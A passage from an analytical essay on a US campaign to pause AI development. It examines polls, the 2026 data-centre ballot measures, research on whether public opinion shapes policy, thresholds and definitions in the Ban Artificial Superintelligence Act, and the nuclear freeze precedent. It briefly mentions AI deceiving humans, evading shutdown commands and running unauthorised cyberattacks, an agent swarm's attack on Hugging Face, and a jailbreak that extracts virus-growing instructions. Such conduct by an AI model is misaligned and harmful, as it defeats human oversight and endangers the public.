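| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Pause powerful AI to assess its safety, slow it for the same purpose, keep the current pace or speed up? | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

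### How the wording moves the answer

Whether a majority supports a pause depends mainly on what other options the poll offers. When Verasight asked people whether they supported or opposed a pause, 67% supported it. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, 47% chose that and only 30% chose the pause. The two results are compatible, since many people who preferred a slowdown might accept a pause if Congress passed one. But a legislator who backs a pause because of the Verasight poll may find that many of its supporters would be just as happy with a rival who backs only a slowdown.

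The AI Policy Institute's survey found an even larger drop. A temporary ban beat no regulation by 46 points but lost to mandatory standards by 45. The institute concludes that voters opposed leaving AI unregulated more than they wanted a prohibition.

This is a reasonable conclusion, but the question's wording favored standards. It described them as guardrails that would prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. If companies knew how to build such guardrails, there would be little reason to pause. Campaigners want a pause mainly because they think nobody knows how. Fairer wording would describe standards that might fail, instead of assuming they would work.

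In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. This is close to the demand in the Future of Life Institute's statement, yet it got nearly four times as much support as the ban did when respondents could choose standards instead. Part of the gap must come from the question format, because people tend to agree with a sensible-sounding sentence when they are offered no alternative. A campaign can honestly quote the 82%, but a legislator would be unwise to expect that share of voters to support a bill.

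Adding a "not sure" option seems to make less difference. Pew offered one and 16% took it, yet the share who thought AI was moving too quickly was almost the same as in AP-NORC's poll. The undecided may be mostly people who would otherwise say the pace is fine. The comparison is rough because the polls were months apart. Surprisingly, the later figure wasn't higher, even though that poll followed the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's warning. Perhaps most people who could be persuaded that AI is moving too fast already had been by February.

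The poll results differ more on who these people are. AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats said "too fast" but only about half of Republicans did, while the AI Policy Institute found little difference between the parties on its main safety questions. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in the institute's survey, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, which is usually more reliable than using volunteer web panels, as the institute did. The questions also differed, so a campaign deciding whether to organise students or pensioners shouldn't rely on either poll alone.

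Mentioning China doesn't turn most people against caution. Fox's poll mentioned staying ahead of China in its question, and four fifths still chose careful development. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China. In Quinnipiac's, 69% thought competing with China was important, and 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation. China seems to matter more when the alternative is a complete stop, since it was one reason people in the CBS poll wanted to slow AI rather than halt it. None of the questions in the table is about America pausing while China continues. Sanders's bill would begin with that kind of pause, as its opponents would certainly point out.

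Pollsters have barely tested whether support holds when people are told what they might lose. In Gallup's poll, 80% chose safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted independent standards on much the same condition. But someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast wouldn't see slower development as a loss. A harder question would mention something respondents might miss, such as part of the value of their pension fund or getting a treatment for a disease sooner.

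### Whether voters act on it

The questions in all these polls named AI, so the polls don't measure how often people think about it unprompted. The number of people who express a view on AI when asked can be far larger than the number who raise it themselves. For example, a politician's staffer told the PauseAI volunteer in Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI.

By November 2026, voters' worry about AI was reaching American politicians. In NBC News' exit poll for the midterms, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). These shares were much higher than the Berkeley experts who discouraged Holly Elmore in 2023 would have expected.

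But the figure is weak evidence of how much voters care about a pause. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the item as covering "AI and data centers" together, so voters worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as voters worried about extinction. Voters could also name any number of issues as major factors. In another exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When CBS asked voters to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "over half" called data centres a major factor, but notes that they weren't the most crucial issue.

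Earlier polling in Wisconsin found the same order. Voters there strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Politicians evidently thought that some votes depended on the issue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development" but then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres, Nazzaro and Frazin report. Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and beat him. Abbott's reversal is better evidence than an exit poll because he gave up a position he had wanted to hold. It also illustrates the risk to campaigners that a politician will first try to satisfy voters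 with an announcement.

It's hard to know how many votes the data centre issue changed. Two thirds of the adults in an August 2026 survey opposed data centres in their communities, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even allowing for their party and ideology. But many Democrats were campaigning against data centres, and people often adopt the views of a candidate they already like. A single survey can't show whether opponents did that or chose the candidate because of the issue.

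### What the data-centre ballots decided

An early count of roughly 45 local measures restricting data centres showed 33 passed, six on course to pass, one defeated and five with no results yet, according to a tracking website cited by Engadget. Many outlets reported that about 33 of the 45 had passed, which makes it sound as if a quarter failed.

The later counts are more lopsided. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) finds that, in the final results, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Other totals differ, partly because trackers cover different periods. *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (Chen, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 measures decided in the whole of 2026 went against development. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 restrictive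 measures approved in November alone. Trackers presumably also disagree about whether to include cases such as a Kansas measure on battery storage, or votes to recall officials who had supported data centres. The usual exception is Harwood, a North Dakota town of under a thousand people, which rejected a rule requiring public hearings before large industrial projects.

Most of these measures fell short of a ban. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not the enormous ones that AI companies want. Other measures gave residents a vote on big projects, changed the terms of local incentives or paused approvals, for 180 days in one Maine measure. At least six places voted to ban construction, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*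 (2026).

WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people in Ohio, the state with the most measures, cited electricity bills, noise, water, pollution and officials who kept projects secret. When the August survey asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned their quality of life, 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% mentioned utility costs.

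Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, argues that a town voting against a server campus is deciding about permits and costs, and that reading the vote as support for a superintelligence ban misrepresents both. This seems mostly right, although the two opinions are related. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a nearby data centre, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. But a company can answer a complaint about electricity by paying for its own power plant and go on training the same models.

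The measures may not slow those models much. WVXU reports that Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were expected to come online nationally by 2027.

More usefully for a campaign, support for limits on data centres was much higher in the votes than in the polls. A statewide poll in October found 57% of Ohio adults in favour of legal limits on the biggest data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit. The following month, limits passed with 80% in Trenton and 87% in Perry. These towns weren't typical. In Trenton, a resident had already started an opposition group because of two proposed projects. Nationally, citizens rather than officials had started more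 than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so those votes took place where somebody already cared enough to start one.

A ballot also offers only two options. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban data centres from their area if the alternative was centres with no AI rules, but 38% would if the alternative came with guardrails, including job protections. Yet the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. Voters there could not choose a data centre with guardrails, because the people who drafted the measure had left them a choice between a ban and existing law. In Congress, by contrast, another member can always propose a milder alternative.

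### How often majorities get their way

*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a research review by the sociologist Paul Burstein, found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy, that the effect was larger on salient issues, and that it remained strong after allowing for interest groups and parties. Three years later Burstein argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers mostly study issues the public already cares about. The public has no settled opinion on most bills in Congress, and pollsters have often not asked about them. The same could easily be true of a low-salience question about training thresholds, even if it isn't true of AI as a whole.

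Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014): once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the preferences of people on middle incomes had almost no effect of their own on policy. They used 1,779 poll questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years.

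Their critics have good objections. Peter Enns pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so ordinary people would often get their way even if politicians listened only to the rich. Omar Bashir argued that if ordinary citizens had plenty of influence, the statistical model would still badly underestimate it. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 proposals, and that the affluent side won just 53% of those.

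For a pause campaign, the dispute over whose opinion counts matters less than how often popular changes happen. In the same data, changes that about 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time, because a minority can stop a bill at many points in American government. A pause, which 67% support in one poll and 30% prefer in another, is likely to have worse odds, particularly since its main opponents can pay for lobbyists.

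Support can also shrink when voters face an actual law. In 2016, national polls put support for background checks on private gun sales above 80%. That November, Maine rejected a measure requiring them, with about 48% in favour, and Nevada approved one with just over 50%. Supporters had outspent opponents in both states. Opponents attacked details, such as how the rules would affect someone lending a gun to a friend, and voters are often more cautious about a legal text than about an idea. Even after it passed, Nevada's law went unenforced because it relied on the FBI to run the checks and the FBI declined.

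The gun measures did much worse than the polls, and the data-centre measures did better. A likely explanation is how strongly voters on each side felt. Many gun owners cared a great deal about background checks, while most supporters only mildly approved of them. With data centres, the people who cared most lived nearby and wanted limits, and the companies on the other side had few votes in Trenton. Money doesn't explain the difference. According to an opposition group's estimate, reported by Mother Jones, technology companies and their allies outspent the local data-centre campaigns by about 100 to 1 and lost almost everywhere.

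A pause only partly resembles either case. Few voters own anything that a pause would take away, which should make it easier to pass than gun control. But supporters don't see AI training where they live, so they don't have the daily reminder that the residents of Trenton had. If most voters have only mild opinions about a pause, legislators will hear mainly from the industry.

### What a campaign would have to measure

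A campaign could begin by making its own polls a harder test of support for a pause. The next Congress will probably consider audits, incident reporting and mandatory standards, so a useful poll would ask respondents to choose between a pause and those measures, and would describe fairly what each might fail to prevent. It would then present the industry's best arguments about China and about costs respondents would notice. A legislator can rely on the people who still choose the pause for support in a political fight over it.

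The same poll should ask which issues will decide people's votes before it mentions AI, and should ask about frontier models and data centres separately. It should also make people choose between their view on AI and something else they value. Public Citizen's memo reports that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI, but most of them already favour a party, so this preference may not change their vote. A campaign could show respondents pairs of invented candidates whose parties and positions vary at random, and see how often people choose a candidate for their position on a pause over one from their own party.

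National polls are of limited use to a legislator who represents one district. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters across New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives. Those who received them were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of their constituents' views, only 11% opened it, and opening it didn't make their impressions of those views more accurate. The results may differ because personal delivery helps, or because New Mexico was unusual. A campaign could test this cheaply by giving district polls on AI to half of the offices it visits and comparing what the two halves do afterwards.

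It would also need to count people who act more than once. PauseAI's email tool could show how many people in each district wrote in March and again in September, and how many of them came to a meeting.

Suppose 300,000 people voted in a district and the incumbent won by 5,000. If the district resembles the country, about 192,000 of them think AI is developing too fast, but the incumbent can't tell from that figure whether supporting a pause is safe. The incumbent would lose if just over 2,500 of their voters, less than 1% of everyone who voted, switched to the other candidate over the issue, since each switch narrows the margin by two. A campaign that could credibly name that many people, after subtracting those who would switch the other way, would have more useful evidence than another poll showing a national majority.

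## Turning "pause" into the text of a law

If a campaign did find 2,500 voters who would switch sides over a pause, the incumbent would want a bill to vote for. No court could enforce the phrase "pause AI", so whoever drafts the bill has to answer at least eight questions, and may lose supporters over each answer.

1. Which systems have to stop? Few people want to halt work on spam filters.
2. How does an inspector recognise one? The drafter could use a model's size, the computing power that went into training it, its test scores or its dangerous abilities, and each measure gives a different list of models.
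3. How long does the halt last?
4. What ends it: a date, a scientific finding or an official's decision?
5. Which countries does it bind?
6. Who checks that companies have stopped?
7. What is exempt? Candidates include medical tools, military work, safety research and repairs to models already in use.
8. What happens to somebody who carries on?

The table compares how four proposals deal with these questions.

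| Question | 2023 open letter | PauseAI | Stop the AI Race | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those more powerful than GPT-4 | The most powerful general-purpose systems | Larger and more capable frontier models | Advanced AI (paused); superintelligence and its precursors (banned) |
| Measure | None | Left to a treaty; earlier versions gave numbers | None | 10<sup>25</sup> training operations for the pause; abilities for the ban |
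| How long | At least six months | No set time | No set time | No set time for the pause; the ban is permanent |
| What ends it | Time, which companies would use to agree on safety rules | Knowing how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | Not in the pledge | A fully staffed federal department with rules in place |
| Countries | All key developers, wherever they are | All, by treaty | Every major company in the world | The United States first, then others by agreement |
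| Who checks | Nobody named | An international agency | Nobody named | The new department |
| Exempt | All other AI work | Narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer | Models already in use | Smaller systems without the banned abilities |
| Penalties | None | Left to a treaty | None | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |

The pledge that Stop the AI Race wants from company heads leaves the most undecided, because each signatory would judge for itself whether the others had "credibly" stopped. MeriTalk reported that, according to Sanders's office, major AI companies had already said they would halt or pause if their systems became too hard to operate safely, but none had taken meaningful steps to act on those statements.

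### What the signatories of 2023 wanted

The Future of Life Institute's letter collected more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. Both were MIT students who wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer-reviewed. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

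Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. These signatories mainly wanted to say publicly that AI was moving too fast, and hoped to alert regulators or the public. Some also thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be careful, since they could cite it when investors asked about delays.

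They agreed even less about what should happen next. James Koppel thought nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli didn't want OpenAI to stop its work, and mainly wanted outsiders to be able to examine its data and training methods. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone. He would have welcomed a clause exempting university laboratories, which Koppel would presumably have strongly opposed.

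The sample is tiny and includes nobody who refused to sign because of the details, but the interviews still count against the simplest version of the claim that details drive supporters away. The letter specified a limit and a length of time, and many of the people interviewed signed it even though they thought the request was wrong or unrealistic. Struckman and Kupiec credit the letter's concreteness with bringing the signatories together. But unlike a professor who signs a letter, a representative who votes for a bill might have to defend each line of it at the next election.

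The companies kept training, and some legislators turned to measures short of a pause. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, presents one such bill, noting that the pause "didn't happen, nor is any future pause likely". Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and wants a complete halt, advised on the bill.

### PauseAI's numbers

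PauseAI put numbers in its proposal, and critics have quoted them ever since. It wanted an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. It also used a score of 86% on a test called MMLU to help define the general AI systems that nobody should train until their safety could be guaranteed. MMLU has roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so the second limit was about GPT-4's level.

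The critics were right about both numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI finished in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and models of that size now run on phones. An agency that had to approve every such training run would spend most of its time reviewing students' projects.

The test score was a better idea because it measures what a model can do. But the questions are public, and a developer who wanted to stay under the limit could train the model to get a few of them wrong. The score also goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model in December 2024 that scored 88.5%, and anyone can download it.

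PauseAI's leaders now describe their demand as a binding treaty and leave most of the drafting to policy organisations, so the case for a pause no longer depends on either figure. It's unclear whether PauseAI has formally withdrawn the figures, and a lobbyist can quote them even if it has. That is a good reason for a volunteer network to publish technical limits only if it means to keep them up to date.

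### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Act contains a pause and a ban, which work differently.

The pause would start immediately and cover any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more to change how it behaves. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department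 to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also have to submit its plans before starting work and get approval before release.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and Landes points out that only another act of Congress could reverse it. It would also cover owning or funding such a system, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

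Company decision-makers, and people acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. Employees who don't make the decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property and have to dissolve. Companies can often treat fines as a business expense, but that would be very hard with these penalties. Some people the penalties might apply to have endorsed the bill, including OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, according to the Los Angeles Times.

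The condition for ending the pause is harder to defend. Government agencies are rarely fully staffed. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until 2013. With a similar delay, the pause would last about three years, although someone who read the bill quickly might expect a few months. Senators who wanted a longer pause could hold up nominations. A president who wanted to end it could staff the department with people from the industry and have them write very weak rules.

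The ban on modifying models could also do harm. Suppose users discovered a trick that got a popular chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The company would usually fix this by fine-tuning the model. Unless the final text exempts safety repairs, the company would have to leave the fault in place or withdraw the chatbot until the department opened.

Another Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors could spot a building site more easily than a training run, and the industry would have a reason to want Congress to legislate. But companies could keep training AI in their existing data centres, and a weak law might be enough to end the halt.

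Neither version of the Sanders and Casar bill had left committee by November. Its sponsors had said it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day after Democrats won, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the agenda "on day 1".

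Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January 2027. They would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, and the charters would be close to that.

### What the threshold catches

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, twice the Act's limit. The bill to pause "advanced AI" would therefore cover a model from March 2023 that is no longer advanced by industry standards. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, and the Act sets a lower one, although the industry has had more than three years to build larger models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025.

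The European Union's AI Act uses the same number, but crossing it only triggers extra duties, such as testing and reporting. A company can accept a low threshold if crossing it means more paperwork, but it will fight much harder against one that stops its work.

Other drafters have chosen different limits. MIRI's proposed treaty forbids training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that emphasises testing, uses 10<sup>26</sup> unless Congress approves a new definition, according to Congress Docket. The table below uses the figures OpenAI and Meta published for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, a figure for DeepSeek-V3 calculated from details DeepSeek published, and outside researchers' estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

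| Model | Approximate training operations | Above 10<sup>24</sup> (MIRI) | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (Sanders and Casar) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (Risk Evaluation Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes | No |
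| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 is the awkward case. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. For this model that gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

or about a third of the Act's limit. This is the same model that beat GPT-4's score on MMLU. The threshold would therefore have paused the weaker model and missed the stronger one, at least by that test.

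This will keep happening, because developers find ways to get more ability out of each operation. The department could lower the limit every year to keep up, but the limit would then cover more small companies and universities. A training limit also doesn't depend on how many copies of a model somebody runs, so it would apply in the same way to one agent and to the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

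Still, a compute threshold lets a company tell before it starts a training run whether the run would break the law, because the company knows roughly how many operations it will use. This advantage is hard to replace, since a company can't know what a model will be able to do until the model exists.

### What the ban covers

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. At the start of September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Walker reported that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. If the definition had been law,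 a prosecutor could have used his statement as evidence that Astra met it.

By the time they introduced the bill, the sponsors were describing a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to their press release, which Orlando Advocate reposted. The change was sensible and probably did them no harm, because few people had read the first version. The new definition still doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. A model could do better than the average adult in most subjects but worse than a specialist in all of them.

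The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The rival Risk Evaluation Act is narrower. It covers only systems that have every characteristic on a list, such as operating on their own for long periods, or that could easily be modified to have them all, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

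That week, Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. This made the term less useful to campaigners. A statute's own definition would still decide what was illegal, but a voter who hears that Congress wants to ban super intelligence might now reasonably think of ChatGPT.

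The widest part of the ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Read literally, "deceiving humans" includes bluffing by a poker program, which the sponsors presumably don't mean to outlaw.

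Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This seems largely right. The sponsors wrote in their press release for the bill that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. They meant this as evidence of danger, but it also suggests that their ban would apply to current models.

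Casar responds that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he praised medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep its model if it does this. But nobody has a reliable way to remove the ability to hack from a model that is good at programming. The British bill has much the same problem.

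The bill has already lost at least one likely ally over its details. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called in early September for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the AI race. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but said "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged that others had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

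### How support shrinks

An invented example shows how much losses like these could matter. Suppose 70% of voters favour a pause, and a bill has five controversial features that each put off a tenth of those supporters. These might be the threshold, the new department, the prison sentences, the lack of a treaty and the condition for ending the pause.

If the losses are independent, so that disliking one clause tells you nothing about whether someone dislikes another, then nine tenths of the remaining supporters survive each clause:

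$$70\% \times 0.9^{5} \approx 41\%$$

The bill would have 51% support after the third clause and lose its majority at the fourth. If the same tenth of supporters objects to every clause, the bill loses 7 points once and keeps 63%. If each of the five clauses drives away a different tenth of the original supporters, half of them leave and support falls to 35% rather than 41%.

So the number of clauses matters less than whether the same people object to all of them. Someone who distrusts the federal government will probably dislike the department, the charters and the prison sentences, so once a bill includes one of these, adding the other two should lose it little further support. Demanding a treaty is riskier, because it might put off people who were happy with the rest.

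The example leaves out that a clause can also attract people. A promise to exempt medical research might win over some of the 30% who opposed a pause. In the example, one objection is also enough to make a supporter leave, which wasn't true of Moshe Vardi.

Pollsters have rarely tested clauses one by one. In 2024 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland showed registered voters arguments for and against several AI proposals before asking their views. About four fifths favoured compulsory testing of some AI programs before release, and about three quarters favoured a new federal agency. This suggests that a Department of Artificial Intelligence wouldn't put many people off. But neither proposal involved halting development, so the survey is weak evidence of support for the clauses that matter most in a pause law.

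A useful survey would show each respondent a version of a bill with a randomly chosen set of clauses. It could estimate how many supporters each clause loses and whether different clauses lose the same people. A drafter could then see whether support for the bill is closer to 63% or 35%.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, which the new group Irreplaceable has taken as its model. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the campaign's founding document in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

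Her demand was simple but specific. It covered two countries, three activities and a class of objects, and it ruled out the most obvious objection by requiring both sides to stop. Either side could check much of it by photographing missile silos from space, whereas nobody can yet tell what an AI training run is for from a photograph.

The campaign won wide public support. Voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved a freeze in November 1980, on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency. In June 1982 perhaps a million people gathered in New York. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. About 60% of the roughly 18 million people who voted on it were in favour, compared with around 70% in most polls. In California, where the opposing campaign was best funded, only about 52% voted for it.

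One of those polls, by the New York Times and CBS News in the spring of 1982, did test the details. It found 72% in favour of a freeze, but majorities opposed one when asked to suppose that the Soviet Union would come out somewhat stronger, or that either side could cheat without being caught. Support rose when people were asked to suppose that the two arsenals were about equal. Opponents of a pause on AI could ask the same questions about China, so campaigners would be wise to poll on them first.

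Congress was harder to persuade than the voters. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a weaker resolution, which Reagan preferred, over the nuclear freeze resolution. The Democrats gained seats in that year's midterms, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, after weeks of amendments had left it open to almost any interpretation. One amendment would have cancelled the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to reduce their arsenals within a reasonable time.

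Later the same month the House voted for money to develop the MX, the kind of missile a freeze would have stopped. Some representatives voted for both, so they could cite the freeze vote to worried constituents and the MX vote to everyone else. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. The following year Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan.

Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed anything. Reagan came to office hostile to arms control, but in May 1982 he proposed talks on cutting long-range weapons, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, gives protesters in America and Europe much of the credit. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, argues more narrowly that the freeze movement helped push the administration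 into negotiating.

Other historians credit Reagan himself or Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, when the American campaign was already fading. Paul Lettow traces Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons to long before the freeze proposal. Reagan's admirers often add that his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to bargain. David Meyer argues that the movement lost its force as politicians adopted its language but removed the substance of its demand.

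Knopf's claim seems the safest, since Reagan's advisers were clearly worried about the movement by 1982 and the timing fits. But even if he is right, the campaign won talks instead of a freeze, and the first big treaty came seven years after Forsberg wrote her proposal. A pause campaign with the same success might get negotiations with China and a law on audits, which people who expect disaster within five years would consider a poor result.

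### Writing an ask that survives drafting

Forsberg's sentence suggests that a campaign's public demand should state who must stop, what they must stop doing and what would let them start again, which is little enough for most people to remember. Numerical thresholds, such as an MMLU score, belong in an annex that a named body can revise, so that nobody has to defend the original figures three years later.

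Inside the annex, training operations are best used as a first filter. A company planning a run above the limit would have to apply for permission, and the regulator would then look at the model's abilities, its safeguards and how many copies the company planned to run. Crossing a low threshold would therefore lead to an inspection, and the regulator would decide later whether to halt the model. The regulator could also call in a model below the limit, such as DeepSeek-V3, if testers found something alarming.

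The condition for ending the pause should be hard for any one faction to control. For example, the Act could have an interim scientific panel take over applications if the department has not issued rules within 18 months. It should also explicitly allow companies to repair models already in use.

Sponsors face a harder choice over whether to put a pause and a ban in one bill. A combined bill loses people who support only one of them. But if the sponsors split it, legislators could vote for a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, take credit for that and let the pause fail. The House did roughly this in 1983, when it voted for a nuclear freeze and then for funding the MX missile. A campaign should at least decide which amendments would make a bill worthless and tell its supporters early, because the day of the vote will be too late to explain.

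A campaign could reasonably ignore most of this advice and stay vague. Opponents can attack any clause it publishes, and they will choose the worst one. AI also changes so fast that a precise demand can look silly before anyone acts on it, as the billion-parameter limit does. Legislators have lawyers who draft better than volunteers do, and legislators may work harder for a bill they wrote themselves. The 2023 letter and the shorter 2025 statement against superintelligence both brought together people who could never have agreed on a statute.

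Someone eventually has to specify what a pause would include. In Texas, Governor Abbott responded to demands to stop data centres with a pause that still allowed some permits. A campaign that has never explained what it means by a pause will struggle to explain why a measure like this falls short.

A vague demand probably works best early, when campaigners mainly need to show that many people care. American campaigners are past that stage, with Democrats about to take over the committees that would rewrite any AI bill. Sanders and Casar have to reintroduce their bill anyway, so they can change it first. The clause that forbids companies to fix their own chatbots would be a good one to change first.

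## Wide or narrow coalitions, and what to say first

When Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill, many of the people willing to ring Congress about AI will be angry about something other than extinction, such as losing work to an image generator or living next to a data centre. A campaign for a pause has to decide whether to recruit these people and, if so, what to say to them first.

### The case for a wide coalition

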